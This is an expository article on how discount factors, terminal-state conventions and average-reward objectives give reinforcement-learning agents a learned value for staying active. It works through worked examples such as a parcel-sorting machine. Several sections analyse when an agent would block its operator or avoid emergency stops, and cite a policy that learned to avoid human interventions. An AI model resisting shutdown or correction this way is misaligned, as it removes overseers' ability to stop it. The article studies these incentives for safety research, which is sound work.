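# Discounting, Horizon and the Learned Value of Staying Active in Reinforcement Learning

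## Running states, terminal states and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and chatbots this way. Many agents earn reward at every step while they run and none after they stop. Training then assigns a high value to still running and a low one, usually zero, to having stopped. This difference worries AI safety researchers because an agent that acts on it might resist a shutdown. To judge whether agents trained with a shorter view of the future would resist less, we need to define a few terms and distinguish some ideas that sound alike.

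In this example, a machine can sort one parcel per step. Its state is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, and here there are only two states, on and off. While the machine is on, it has two actions. Sorting earns a reward of 1 and leaves it on, while stopping earns nothing and switches it off. An operator can also switch it off. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. The simplest policy here is to always sort.

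The agent's objective is the return, the total of its rewards from the current step onwards. For a machine that sorts forever, the plain total is infinite. So is the total for a lazy machine that sorts only every tenth parcel, and a measure that cannot tell those two apart is no use for learning. The usual repair is to count later rewards for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 with the symbol γ (gamma):

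return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, the parcel on the belt now counts for 1, the next for 0.9, and the one after for 0.81. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. For the sorting machine, being on is worth 1 now plus γ times the value of being on one step later, so V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1−γ). This value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

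Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end and favours earlier rewards. The preference for earlier rewards can be slight. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

He also interprets discounting as treating the future as if the whole interaction had a 1−γ chance of ending at every step. Without discounting, a parcel machine with a 1% chance of breaking down permanently after each parcel would collect a total reward of 100 on average, the same as the value of the everlasting machine at γ = 0.99. Using a low γ therefore means valuing the present as if the interaction were likely to end soon, whether or not it is.

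### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks. It is called the effective horizon, and it is approximately the number of future steps that carry most of the weight in a discounted sum. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents at ten discount factors. The horizon roughly doubled from each factor to the next, from 2 steps at γ = 0.5 to 512 at γ = 0.998, and the highest factor, γ = 1, had an infinite horizon.

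If the reward is constant, the first H steps contribute a fraction 1 − γ^H of the discounted value. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ^H is about 0.37, so about 63% of the sorting machine's value comes from its next hundred parcels and the rest from later ones.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of value inside the horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 7 |
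| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 4,603 |

A good deal of value therefore lies past the horizon. The table also shows that a small increase in γ can lengthen the horizon greatly. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

Some theorists, as in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), define the horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share ε of the weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and the last column of the table uses ε = 1%. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use the same term for a different quantity, roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to find the next optimal action.

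All these horizons are measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. In Murphy's example, an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds at γ = 0.95 has a horizon of twenty steps, or two seconds. At γ = 0.99, the parcel machine's horizon is less than two minutes if it sorts a parcel a second, and about four days if it sorts one an hour. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) adjusts γ so that the horizon covers the same physical time however often the controller acts. It also gives one reason engineers do not simply push γ towards 1. With a longer horizon, more actions could be credited with any given reward, which makes learning harder.

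### Where stopping gets its zero

The off state also needs a value. By convention, a terminal state, which ends the agent's activity, leads only back to itself, with zero reward each time. Its value therefore satisfies V = 0 + γV, so V = 0 for any γ below 1. This convention lets one formula for the return cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

The off state's value of zero is therefore a convention, and whether stopping looks bad depends on the value of continuing to run. Suppose that sorting earned a reward of −1 per parcel instead of 1. Running forever at γ = 0.99 would be worth −100, and the off state, still at zero, would be the best state. Designers of maze tasks use this when they give the agent a negative reward for every step it spends inside. A designer can also attach a reward to stopping, and then stopping is worth that reward.

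A task that runs until it reaches a terminal state is episodic. Chess games and chatbot conversations are examples, and the agent starts again from the beginning after each one. Tasks that could go on without limit are continuing tasks (Murphy calls them "continual"), and for these some researchers replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step. Discounting is optional when an episode has a fixed, known length, because the undiscounted total is finite. With 300 steps left and γ = 1, the sorting machine's value is 300, then 299 one step later, and so on down to 0.

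In practice, the two kinds of task are easy to confuse. Experimenters often cut a continuing task into short training runs so that the agent meets a variety of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many then wrongly treat the cut as a real ending. At a real ending, the learning target for the last state is the final reward alone, but at a timeout, they say, the target should also include the discounted value of the state in which time ran out. For the parcel machine at γ = 0.99, provided its state includes the time remaining, the last step before the cut is worth 1 if the experimenter treats the cut as a real ending and 100 if the experimenter treats it as a timeout, even though the machine and its rewards are the same.

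### Size, behaviour and attachment

The value gap is the value of continuing to run minus the value of stopping. For the parcel machine, it is 1/(1−γ) − 0. Different evidence is needed to establish how large the gap is, whether it changes what the agent does, and whether it creates an attachment to running, meaning a learned disposition to keep running that persists when running no longer serves the rewarded task.

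We can calculate the size of a gap in value if we know the rewards and how the environment works. For a trained agent, we can also read off the estimates it has learned, though they may be wrong. Agents typically learn these by temporal-difference learning, which nudges each state's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. But the size of a gap means little by itself, because it depends on the units. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) multiplies every return by 1−γ, which keeps returns between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. On that scale, the parcel machine's running state is worth exactly 1 at every discount factor. The thousandfold gap at γ = 0.999 disappears, although the best action stays the same.

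Behaviour depends on how the gap compares with any reward for stopping. If stopping earns nothing, the parcel machine should sort at every γ, even at γ = 0, because an immediate reward of 1 is better than none. If the machine is offered a one-off reward of 20 for switching itself off, the best choice depends on the discount factor. It does better to take the 20 when γ is below 0.95 and to go on sorting when γ is above 0.95.

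Two small decision problems from Samiei and colleagues show that the size of a change in value can be a poor guide to whether the best action changes. In the first, turning left gives an immediate reward of 10, while turning right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 8 again at γ = 0.8, so the best action switches from left to right and back as γ rises. In the second, turning left gives 10 and turning right leads to a large delayed reward. The best action changes only once, a little below γ = 0.5. Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of the right branch rises from 12.5 to 131, but the best action stays the same.

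Theorems can establish what an optimal agent would do across a whole class of environments, but learned policies often fall short of optimal ones. Finding out what a trained agent does therefore requires experiments, ideally ones that vary the discount factor and hold everything else fixed. Pardo and colleagues found a case directly relevant to running states. In a simulated movement task with a bonus for staying alive, an agent trained at γ = 1 with no information about the time remaining learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

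That agent kept itself running, but its behaviour in the task does not show whether it valued running for its own sake. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) describes two idealised agents. One maximises the discounted number of steps for which it is alive, and the other maximises discounted reward and stays alive only because that helps it earn reward. Altman argues that an outside observer cannot reliably tell them apart. The parcel machine is an extreme case because it earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running, so the two objectives rank every possible plan the same way and longer observation would not distinguish them.

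An experimenter can distinguish an agent that maximises reward from one that maximises its time alive only by changing the reward for running. With a reward of −1 per parcel, the first should stop and the second should carry on sorting. A reward of zero is not enough, because running and stopping then have the same value, so an agent that maximises reward might also carry on.

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then used a drug that causes nausea to put them off the pellets. When they next had the lever, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed much less, while those that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. This suggests that long training had turned the pressing into a habit.

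The test needs care when applied to machines, because an agent that acts on stored values without planning ahead must experience the new outcome many times before those values change. A sorter with a stored value of 100 for its running state will keep sorting for a while after the reward turns negative, simply because that value is out of date. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of attachment until the estimates have caught up, and much stronger evidence after that.

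Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that experimenters can copy a machine exactly, which nobody can do with a patient, and so can compare a trained machine with an otherwise identical copy that never had the training in question. They also separate changes of ability from changes of disposition. An agent that keeps running because it never learned to use the off switch is not showing an attachment to staying active. They also separate lasting states, which are stored in the weights (the internal numbers that training sets), from states that exist only while some text is in a language model's context. A chatbot that pleads for its life after reading a story about a doomed robot, but shows no such concern in a fresh conversation, has not acquired a lasting disposition.

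Comparing a trained agent with an untrained copy can show that training made a difference, but not that the discount factor did. Testing the effect of the horizon requires training agents from the same starting weights, on the same task and with the same rewards, but at different values of γ, then exposing them to the same change in the reward for running. Even this comparison is not fully controlled, because agents with different discount factors act differently during training and so learn from different experience.

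## How value accumulates in running states under discounting

The parcel machine earns 1 per step and is worth 1/(1−γ) if it runs forever. With a reward of r per step, its value is r + γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, a geometric series in which each term is γ times the one before. Subtracting γ times the series from the series itself cancels every term except the first, so V − γV = r, and therefore

V = r/(1−γ)

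If the machine stops after k steps, the same subtraction leaves r − γ^k r, and the total is r(1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

### How learning builds the value up

A learning agent cannot simply add up this series, because it does not know in advance which rewards are coming. It starts with guesses and corrects them. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, write the simplest temporal-difference rule as

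V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the state the agent has just left, R is the reward it received, and S′ is the state it reached. The step size α controls how large each correction is.

Suppose the parcel machine always sorts, γ is 0.99, the value estimates for the on and off states start at zero, and α is 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate. A sweep updates every state once. The first sweep sets the value of being on to 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, the second to 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and the third to about 2.97. After k sweeps the estimate is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ), which is the value of a machine with k parcels left to sort. Each sweep therefore extends the estimate one parcel further into the future. The value of being off stays at 0.

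| Discount factor γ | After 10 sweeps | After 100 sweeps | After 1,000 sweeps | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 632.3 | 1,000 |

After ten sweeps, the estimates at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 are almost the same, although the final values differ tenfold. Comparing the two agents early in training would show hardly any effect of the horizon.

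Practical learners use a smaller step size because random rewards and transitions can make a single experience misleading. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − α(1−γ) with each update. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the machine's estimated value takes about 1,000 updates to reach 63. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end earned 7, stepping off the left end earned 1, and both led back to the middle. All other moves earned nothing. An agent that moves at random earns 0.25 per step, so estimates that start at zero are about 2.5 too low at γ = 0.9 and 25 too low at γ = 0.99. Ordinary TD learning eventually removed the error at γ = 0.9 but was much slower at γ = 0.99.

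The agent has to learn the value of running, but the software supplies the zero for stopping. *ReBound* (2026), which concerns fast autonomous driving, shows where it enters. In Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of actions, the target for each update is

r + γ(1−c) × (value of the best next action)

where c is 1 if the step ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. When c is 1, the second part vanishes and only r remains. A designer need not add any penalty for crashing, because a crash already removes all the value that would have followed.

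The off state's value is zero from the start, while the running state's value has to climb, so the action that looks best can change during training. Suppose the parcel machine again gets a reward of 20 for switching itself off. After ten sweeps at γ = 0.99, its estimate for sorting one more parcel and carrying on is 10.5, so stopping looks better. Sorting looks better from the 22nd sweep onwards.

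### The constant that all running states share

The parcel machine has only one running state. Most agents move among many, and some are worth more than others. For a policy that runs forever and can get from any state to any other, Naik and colleagues use a result published by David Blackwell in 1962 to split the value of a state into three parts:

value = average reward/(1−γ) + relative value + error term

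The average reward per step doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so the first part is the same for every state. A state's relative value is how much more or less total reward the agent collects by starting there than it would by receiving the average at every step. The error term shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

Naik and colleagues illustrate the split with a loop of three states. The agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other two, so its average reward is 1. The relative values of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0.

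| Discount factor γ | Shared constant | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 2.0 |

As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the constant grows twentyfold, while the difference in value between the best and worst states shrinks slightly. When an agent chooses between two moves that both keep it running, the constant cancels because it is part of both values. It still matters when comparing whole policies, because a machine that sorts every parcel has a larger constant than one that sorts every tenth.

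If the loop also has an off switch, the off state is worth 0 and contains no share of the constant, so the constant does not cancel when running is compared with shutdown. An agent in state B should give up at most about 2 units of reward to move immediately to A, whichever of the three discount factors it uses. To avoid an immediate shutdown, it should give up as much as 3.93 units at γ = 0.8 and 98.99 at γ = 0.99. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 100 therefore barely changes how much reward the agent should give up to reach A, but multiplies how much it should give up to avoid shutdown by about 25.

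In practice, a large constant can disturb an agent's choices among running states because it makes learning harder. A neural network has to approximate the constant in every state, and small errors in a value near 100 can hide a difference of 2. Wan and colleagues tested four widely used algorithms on simulated robots in continuing tasks. On a humanoid robot that the simulator stood up again after each fall, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the algorithms' advantage over random movement by between 42% and 75%. Adding 100 to every reward should not change the best policy in such a task, but it left three of the four algorithms doing worse than random movement. Naik and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average reward before learning. Without such a correction, odd behaviour in an agent with a long horizon may only mean that it learned badly.

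### What an agent would pay to avert a stop

Suppose an operator is going to switch the parcel machine off straight after the current parcel. The machine earns the reward for this parcel either way. If the operator goes ahead, the rest is worth 0. If something prevents the shutdown, the rest is worth r/(1−γ), one step from now. The most that a machine maximising discounted reward would give up now to avert the stop is therefore

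γr/(1−γ)

With a reward of r = 1 per step, an agent that stops running loses discounted future reward worth 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. This loss is always r less than the full difference in value between running and stopped states, because the agent still receives the current step's reward.

If the machine stops after d steps, it earns the next d rewards and loses the later ones, which have a discounted value of γ^d r/(1−γ). In the table, a stop after 0 steps means that the machine shuts off before it earns the current reward.

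| Discount factor γ | Stop after 0 steps | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 90.4 | 36.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 990 | 905 |

A lower discount factor reduces the value of averting any stop, and by a far larger factor when the stop is distant. The value at γ = 0.99 is 11 times the value at γ = 0.9 for a stop one step away, and more than 100,000 times for a stop a hundred steps away.

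In the first row, where γ = 0, the machine would give up no reward to avert a stop that comes after the current parcel, but it would give up as much as 1 to avert a stop that would make it lose the current parcel. This is because fully short-sighted training counts only the reward from the present step. Such training also gives the machine no reason to leave the off switch alone. If disabling the switch loses no reward now and affects only later steps, disabling it and leaving it alone have the same value at γ = 0.

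Whether the value of staying active changes a machine's behaviour depends on how much reward it gives up to avoid being stopped. Suppose the machine earns 1 for each parcel it sorts, at one parcel per step. Blocking the operator takes one step, during which it sorts nothing, and then it runs forever. If it would otherwise be switched off after the current parcel, blocking earns γ/(1−γ) and sorting earns 1, so blocking is better whenever γ is above 0.5. The size of the reward doesn't affect this threshold, because scaling it multiplies both returns by the same factor. If the stop is 100 steps away, blocking is better when γ exceeds about 0.967, which is an effective horizon of about 30 steps. Cutting the horizon from 1,000 steps to 100 would therefore lower the value of averting that stop from 905 to 37, but blocking would still be the better action.

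A stop may also be uncertain. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking down after each parcel, its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99γV, so V = 1/(1−0.99γ). This is 9.2 at γ = 0.9, 50.3 at γ = 0.99 and 91.0 at γ = 0.999. Compared with a machine that never breaks down, the risk lowers the value by 8%, 50% and 91%, respectively. As γ approaches 1, the value rises towards 100, the machine's expected undiscounted total.

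Robot engineers use this sensitivity to train robots to respect limits. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", presents a method for legged robots. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the training software gives the step a termination probability δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward from that point on by 1−δ. This reduces the robot's future reward but does not stop it from moving. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies the method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. A fall sets δ to 1 and removes all later reward, while excessive joint speed gives a smaller δ that grows with the excess. According to the paper, the smaller penalties do not guarantee safety, because the best policy will still break a limit when the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from early termination.

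The same mechanism can have a worse effect when a person decides whether to stop the policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which an expert watches a policy and can trigger an emergency stop. When the software treated the stop as a termination, the loss of future reward outweighed everything else in the objective. The policy learned to avoid intervention and caused fewer stops, even with the reward for fine-tuning fixed at zero, but its success rate at the task collapsed.

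The value an agent would lose by stopping affects its behaviour only if the agent also expects that it might stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. They proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action it actually follows, tends to zero even if the true risk does not. AIXI makes observations only while it survives, so its experience always favours the hypothesis that its surroundings are safe. Such an agent could place a high value on running and still give up nothing to protect itself. Agents trained over many episodes differ because their training data contain thousands of endings.

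### Negative and shifted rewards

These values all assume that running earns a positive reward. If the machine instead receives a reward of −1 for each parcel it sorts, stopping is the better choice, and a longer horizon increases the advantage of stopping.

Martin and colleagues proved a general version for an agent that knows its environment. They showed that death is equivalent to a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has positive value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards between −1 and 0 it is the best. They tentatively suggested negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent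 enough to do so, but acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

Robot engineers meet the same reversal in practice. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines balancing a simulated pendulum upright, in episodes that end early if it strays too far. When the rewards were negative, early endings created a false solution in which the controller ended the episode as fast as it could. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), on a walking exoskeleton, recommends always keeping the reward positive, because otherwise the agent tends to "kill itself on purpose".

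One remedy is to give the robot a constant positive reward at each step. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk using human motion, does this to discourage early endings and keep the total reward above zero. A bonus of b per step adds b/(1−γ) to the value of running forever. The bonus is meant to discourage falling, but the robot receives it equally for any behaviour that keeps the episode going. It can therefore cause a survival bias, a tendency to prolong episodes because each running step adds reward and ending has a value of zero.

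Mixing rewards and penalties causes a subtler problem, because the factor 1−δ in the method for legged robots shrinks both. Suppose a violent movement earns a reward of 1 for progress and a penalty of 3 for energy use, giving a net reward of −2. If the movement also breaks a limit and δ is 0.5, the net reward rises to −1, so the robot gets a better reward by breaking the limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* therefore replaces each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as a reward for low power use that falls towards zero as power rises. Breaking a limit can then only reduce the total reward.

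Adding the same constant c to every reward in a continuing task adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every state and leaves the best policy unchanged. If episodes can end at different times, adding a constant can reverse the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward per step is changed to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. This happens because the constant raises the value of every state except the terminal one, which stays at zero. If every possible path had the same length, the constant would add the same amount to each and their order would not change.

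This matters for reward functions that engineers learn from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A common method assumes that people tend to favour the clip with the larger total reward. If both clips last n steps, adding c to every reward adds cn to both totals and changes no prediction. The choices therefore contain no information about c, yet c can determine whether the agent should finish its task. Knox and colleagues found that the method performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes vary in length unless they corrected for the unknown offset. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a correction that extends each finished episode with extra steps in the terminal state and fixes their reward at zero. Without a correction, an agent could learn to place a high value on continuing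 to run because of an offset that nobody chose.

### Endings with their own payoff

If stopping gives a reward of T, the value gap between running and stopping is r/(1−γ) − T. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) describes a robot moving around a grid three squares high and four wide. One exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. The robot moves in an unintended direction a fifth of the time, so it may enter the wrong exit by accident. The best policy depends on the reward for each step spent in the grid.

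| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.63 | In most squares, head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.43 to −0.085 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and accept some risk |
| −0.04 | Take a safer route to the good exit, even if it is longer |
| −0.022 to 0 | Go to the good exit and take no risk at all of the bad one |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits |

Gao's calculations leave out discounting, so any positive reward per step, r, eventually outweighs the good exit. With discounting, a robot beside the good exit gets 1 for leaving and roughly r/(1−γ) for staying, so it should stay only if r is greater than 1−γ. At 0.05 per step, staying is worth 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99, so shortening the horizon from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9 changes the best action from staying in the grid to leaving it.

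Changing the payoff can alter stopping behaviour even when the horizon stays the same. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to generate an image, then check and repair it over several rounds until it declared the image done. In the first version, stopping on a faulty image carried a penalty of 0.5 and stopping on a correct one earned no bonus, so stopping broke even only when the model was certain the image was correct. The second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one, and stopping then broke even at 50% confidence. Of the model's 116 failures, 112 were faulty images on which it stopped early, and final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. The second version introduced both changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

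Two reward schemes can also produce the same preferences with very different value gaps. A controller learning to balance a pole can receive a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, or a penalty of 1 when it falls and nothing otherwise. If the pole falls after K steps, the first scheme gives a return of (1−γ^K)/(1−γ) and the second gives −γ^K. Adding 1 to the second and dividing by 1−γ produces the first, so the two schemes rank all plans in the same order. But at γ = 0.99, the gap between never falling and falling at once is 100 under the first scheme and 1 under the second. Replacing a reward for running with a penalty for ending would therefore shrink the value estimates without changing how the controller ranks running against stopping. The difference in scale matters only when the task includes another reward, such as a penalty for energy use, that is not scaled down by the same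 factor.

### Completion rewards and deadlines

Many tasks give only one reward, when the agent finishes, so rewards do not accumulate along the way. A completion reward of 1 that is n steps away is worth γ^n, which never exceeds 1. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.37 from a hundred steps away and 0.90 from ten.

Such an agent still loses something if an operator interrupts it, and it loses more the closer it is to finishing the job. A longer horizon makes distant jobs worth protecting. If the agent is interrupted 1,000 steps before completion, it loses 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at γ = 0.999. But it would give up at most 1 in reward to avert a stop, while the parcel machine at γ = 0.999 would give up as much as 999.

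Rewarding completed work limits the value of running only if the return ends with the job. If new jobs keep following and their rewards count towards the same return, a reward of 1 every ten steps, starting ten steps from now, is worth γ^10/(1−γ^10). This is about 9.5 at γ = 0.99 and 99.5 at γ = 0.999, close to the average reward per step, 0.1, divided by 1−γ.

A fixed deadline also limits the running machine's value. With m steps left, that value is r(1−γ^m)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and r = 1, it falls from 95.1 with 300 steps left to 63.4 with 100, 9.6 with ten and 0 at the deadline. TD learning produced the same values in the opposite order in the first example. When the deadline is much closer than the effective horizon, the discount factor has little effect. With ten steps left, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value only from 9.6 to 10.0.

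The gap shrinks like this only if the agent cannot move the deadline. With ten steps left at γ = 0.99, the remaining parcels are worth 9.6, but removing the deadline would add 90.4, the value listed in the earlier table for averting a stop ten steps away. An agent that could remove its deadline would therefore gain nearly as much as one that could avert an immediate shutdown.

The agent must also be able to tell how much time is left. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and the machine's state is simply "on". TD learning has one estimate for all 100 steps. The machine is still on after 99 of every 100 updates, so the estimate settles around the value of a machine with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. At γ = 0.99 this is about 50, even on the last step, when the true value is 1.

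## What average-reward learning does to the value of stopping

An agent can compare endless streams of reward without discounting by using their long-run average reward. This is the value that total reward divided by the number of steps approaches as the run gets longer. It is 1 for the parcel machine and 0.1 for the lazy machine that sorts only every tenth parcel, so it ranks the two correctly. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the measure to work that Ronald Howard published in 1960.

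The average alone cannot guide an agent from one step to the next, because no single step changes it. The agent therefore also learns each state's relative value, its total reward measured against the average. The learning rule is TD learning with two changes: it subtracts the average from each reward and leaves out the discount factor. The target for a state becomes

R − average reward + relative value of the next state

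The three-state loop pays 3, 0 and 0, so its average reward is 1 per step. An agent starting from A has earned 2 more than average after one step, 1 more after two and exactly the average after three, and then the pattern repeats. These differences average 1, which is the relative value of A. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

The three numbers would satisfy the rule equally well if we added 10 to each. Hisaki and Ono (2024) note in *RVI-SAC* that the equation for the best policy fixes these values only up to a constant, so only the differences between states are meaningful. We can compare a discounted value directly with the off state's zero, but to compare a relative value we must first work out what being off is worth on the same scale.

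### The average as the limit of a long horizon

Multiplying a discounted value by 1−γ turns it into a reward per step. For state A of the loop, this gives 1.23 at γ = 0.8, 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and 1.01 at γ = 0.99, and for state B it gives 0.79, 0.90 and 0.99. Both approach the average reward of 1, because the relative values stay about the same size while 1−γ shrinks towards zero.

The optimal policies also converge as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal at every discount factor from some critical value up to 1. That policy also earns the highest possible average reward. If another policy earned more per step, the factor 1/(1−γ) would eventually magnify that advantage beyond any difference in relative value. But a policy with the highest average reward may not be optimal at discount factors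 near 1, because one-time rewards don't affect the average. A parcel machine that skips a free one-off bonus of 20 has the same average as one that takes it.

The critical discount factor depends on the task. For the parcel machine that can block its operator by giving up one parcel, it was about 0.967 when the stop was 100 steps away. It rises to about 0.995 for a stop 1,000 steps away and to about 0.9993 for one 10,000 steps away. The last value corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 1,400 steps. The critical discount factor is below 1 for every finite delay, so a machine that maximises average reward blocks the operator however distant the stop is.

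In a grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical discount factor γ of about 0.83. Agents settled on worse policies below that value and learned more slowly above it. The critical value is hard to calculate even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works, so designers usually have to tune γ by experiment.

### When stopping is permanent

If switching off is permanent, the parcel machine's average is 0, however many parcels it sorted first. If it runs forever, its average is 1. Suppose it can disable its off switch by giving up 1,000,000 units of reward. Its average is 0.9 after 10 million steps, 0.999 after a billion, and 1 in the limit. An average-reward machine would therefore give up any finite one-off amount of reward to avoid a permanent stop, and it would not accept a permanent stop in return for any finite reward. It would make the same sacrifice for even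 a 1% chance of running forever, because an expected average of 0.01 is better than 0. The discounted machine at γ = 0.99 would give up at most 99 units to avoid a stop due after the current parcel.

But the same objective gives the machine no reason to delay a stop that it cannot avoid. Its average reward is 0 whether it stops now or after a million parcels. If the machine will certainly break down one day whatever it does, every policy averages 0, and sorting is no better than standing idle. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the problem with two policies that each collect a total reward of 2 before reaching a permanent zero-reward state. Both average 0, although discounting favours one of them. The unlimited aversion to stopping therefore appears only when the agent has some chance of running forever, which no physical machine has.

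Average-reward algorithms also tend to rule out permanent stops by assumption. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other under any policy, which a permanent off state would make impossible. Such a state would also end the agent's only stream of experience, so in practice engineers return the agent to the start and continue training.

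### When stopping leads to a restart

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a second model of ending, in which a resetting state replaces the permanent off state. Its only action returns the agent to a starting state, for a reward of 0. Suppose the operator always switches the parcel machine back on, and the machine misses five steps. On each of them it earns 0 instead of the average of 1, so the stop costs 5. In general,

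cost of a stop = average reward × steps missed + any reset penalty + relative value of the state it leaves − relative value of the state where it restarts

The difference in relative value can make stopping attractive. In the three-state loop, an agent in B has to take two unrewarded steps to get back to A, where the next reward is. If a reset took one step and put the agent in A, the loss from stopping would be 1 + (−1) − 1 = −1, so the agent would gain by switching itself off.

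The next table compares the two models for a parcel machine that stops before it earns the current reward.

| Objective | Cost of a permanent stop | Cost of a stop with five missed steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Average reward | Unlimited | 5 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the reward lost to a permanent stop by 100, but increases the reward lost to a brief one by only about a fifth. If a restart reliably follows, shortening a long horizon therefore does little to weaken the machine's incentive to avoid stopping, which depends mostly on how long it stays off.

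If the operator has a 1% chance of switching the machine back on at each step, the machine misses 100 steps on average and loses 100 in reward. A machine that discounts at γ = 0.99 loses the same amount from a permanent stop. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a general version of this equivalence. If a process restarts with probability 1−γ at every step, its long-run average reward equals 1−γ times the discounted value of its starting state, because each stretch between restarts lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average and has an expected total reward equal to that discounted value. An average-reward agent that faces random restarts therefore ranks its policies from the start as a discounted agent would without restarts.

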